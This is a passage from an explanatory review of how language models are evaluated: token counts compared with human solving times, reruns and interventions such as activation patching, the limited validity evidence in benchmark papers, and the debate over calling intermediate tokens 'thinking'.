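Accuracy is of little use when a model solves every version of an item. Hu and Wang therefore used token counts to compare easier and harder sums. They made four kinds of comparison, such as adding two numbers or three, and adding with or without carrying. The harder sums took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. A sum with three numbers might take more tokens just because there is more to copy, so carrying is the better test. People took significantly longer on sums that required carrying when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in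 words. GPT-OSS-120B also used significantly more tokens when carrying was required in sums written in digits, although the smaller GPT-OSS-20B matched the human pattern less well. This is fair evidence that the larger model's token count reflects something about the steps in a sum, but it does not show that the model carries as people do.

### Reruns, interventions and the missing population

A model can answer an item afresh each time, so a researcher can give it the same item 100 times and estimate its chance of success on that one item. If it succeeds 62 times, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 52 to 71 per cent. The researcher can also change one word of the item and repeat the procedure. The model has to stay the same throughout, but companies can update the models they offer online without notice, so Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact model identifier and the time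 of every request.

If a model's internal workings are accessible, researchers can also intervene on them directly, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did with decisions to use a tool. Another method, activation patching, copies activity from one run into another. Suppose a model answers 7 to 3(x − 2) = x + 8 and 8 to 3(x − 2) = x + 10. The researcher copies the activity at one point in the second run into the first. If the first run's answer changes from 7 to 8, that activity carried information that distinguished the two equations.

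People differ in knowledge and skill, but nearly all of them have a small short-term memory and can look at only one place at a time, which is why Ericsson and Simon could predict which thoughts a new participant would be able to report. Language models have no such common design. They differ in size, architecture and training, and a new version may work differently from the last. Hu and Wang cite work in which models trained to imitate another model's chains of thought kept their general form, but the average correlation between token counts and human times fell from .64 to .34.

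The missing population also affects how researchers can interpret scores. Psychologists validate a personality test partly by studying factor loadings, which show how strongly each answer reflects the underlying trait. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that if these loadings differ for models, a model's score will not predict what the same score predicts for people. Researchers can estimate new loadings from a collection of models, but many models share training text or descend from one another, so 50 of them may provide much less information than 50 unrelated people.

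### Validity evidence in benchmark papers

Benchmark developers often publish little evidence about what their scores mean. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
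| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4 per cent is a lenient count, because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. It also covers far more than response processes. The coding was only moderately reliable: chance-corrected agreement averaged .52 on the 46 articles that reviewers coded twice.

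The lack of statistical tests is the hardest gap to excuse, because benchmark developers can calculate confidence intervals from results they have already collected. Running the models again without the question or the options also costs little for most multiple-choice benchmarks, whereas recruiting students for a cognitive laboratory is expensive.

### Whether to use human categories at all

Some researchers object to describing models with terms such as "thinking" and "effort". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that money spent on making intermediate tokens easier for people to interpret might be better spent on other work, such as programs that independently check answers. Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Semantics* that further training made a model's solutions more accurate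 without making its intermediate steps more valid. The length of the intermediate text was also largely unrelated to how much computation a problem required. If that held generally, token count would be a poor measure of effort.

Defenders of the comparison reply that it can be useful without a shared mechanism. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares token counts with human times on decisions about online content, but explicitly does not claim that people and models decide by similar internal processes. Hu and Wang agree with de Varda and colleagues that a chain of thought can be informative without being a transparent record of computation, since people's verbal protocols are not transparent either. Their results on carrying are also hard to explain if length never reflects the steps in a problem. The conflict with Valmeekam and colleagues may come from differences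 in training and tasks.

The objection is strongest against categories that include a motive or an experience. Calling a short chain of thought "disengaged" suggests that the model could have tried harder and chose not to, which a token count cannot show. Categories such as "uses the question" or "tries each option" are easier to defend, because researchers can test the predictions that follow from them by removing the question or changing an option.

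The claim also affects how much evidence a category needs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires behavioural evidence about response processes when researchers evaluate a model's abilities, and also interventions on the model's internal mechanism when they present it as an explanation of human cognition. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model could therefore rely on tests that change the description of the patient and check the answers. A psychologist who claims that a model carries digits in arithmetic as people do would also have to find that step inside the network and alter it.
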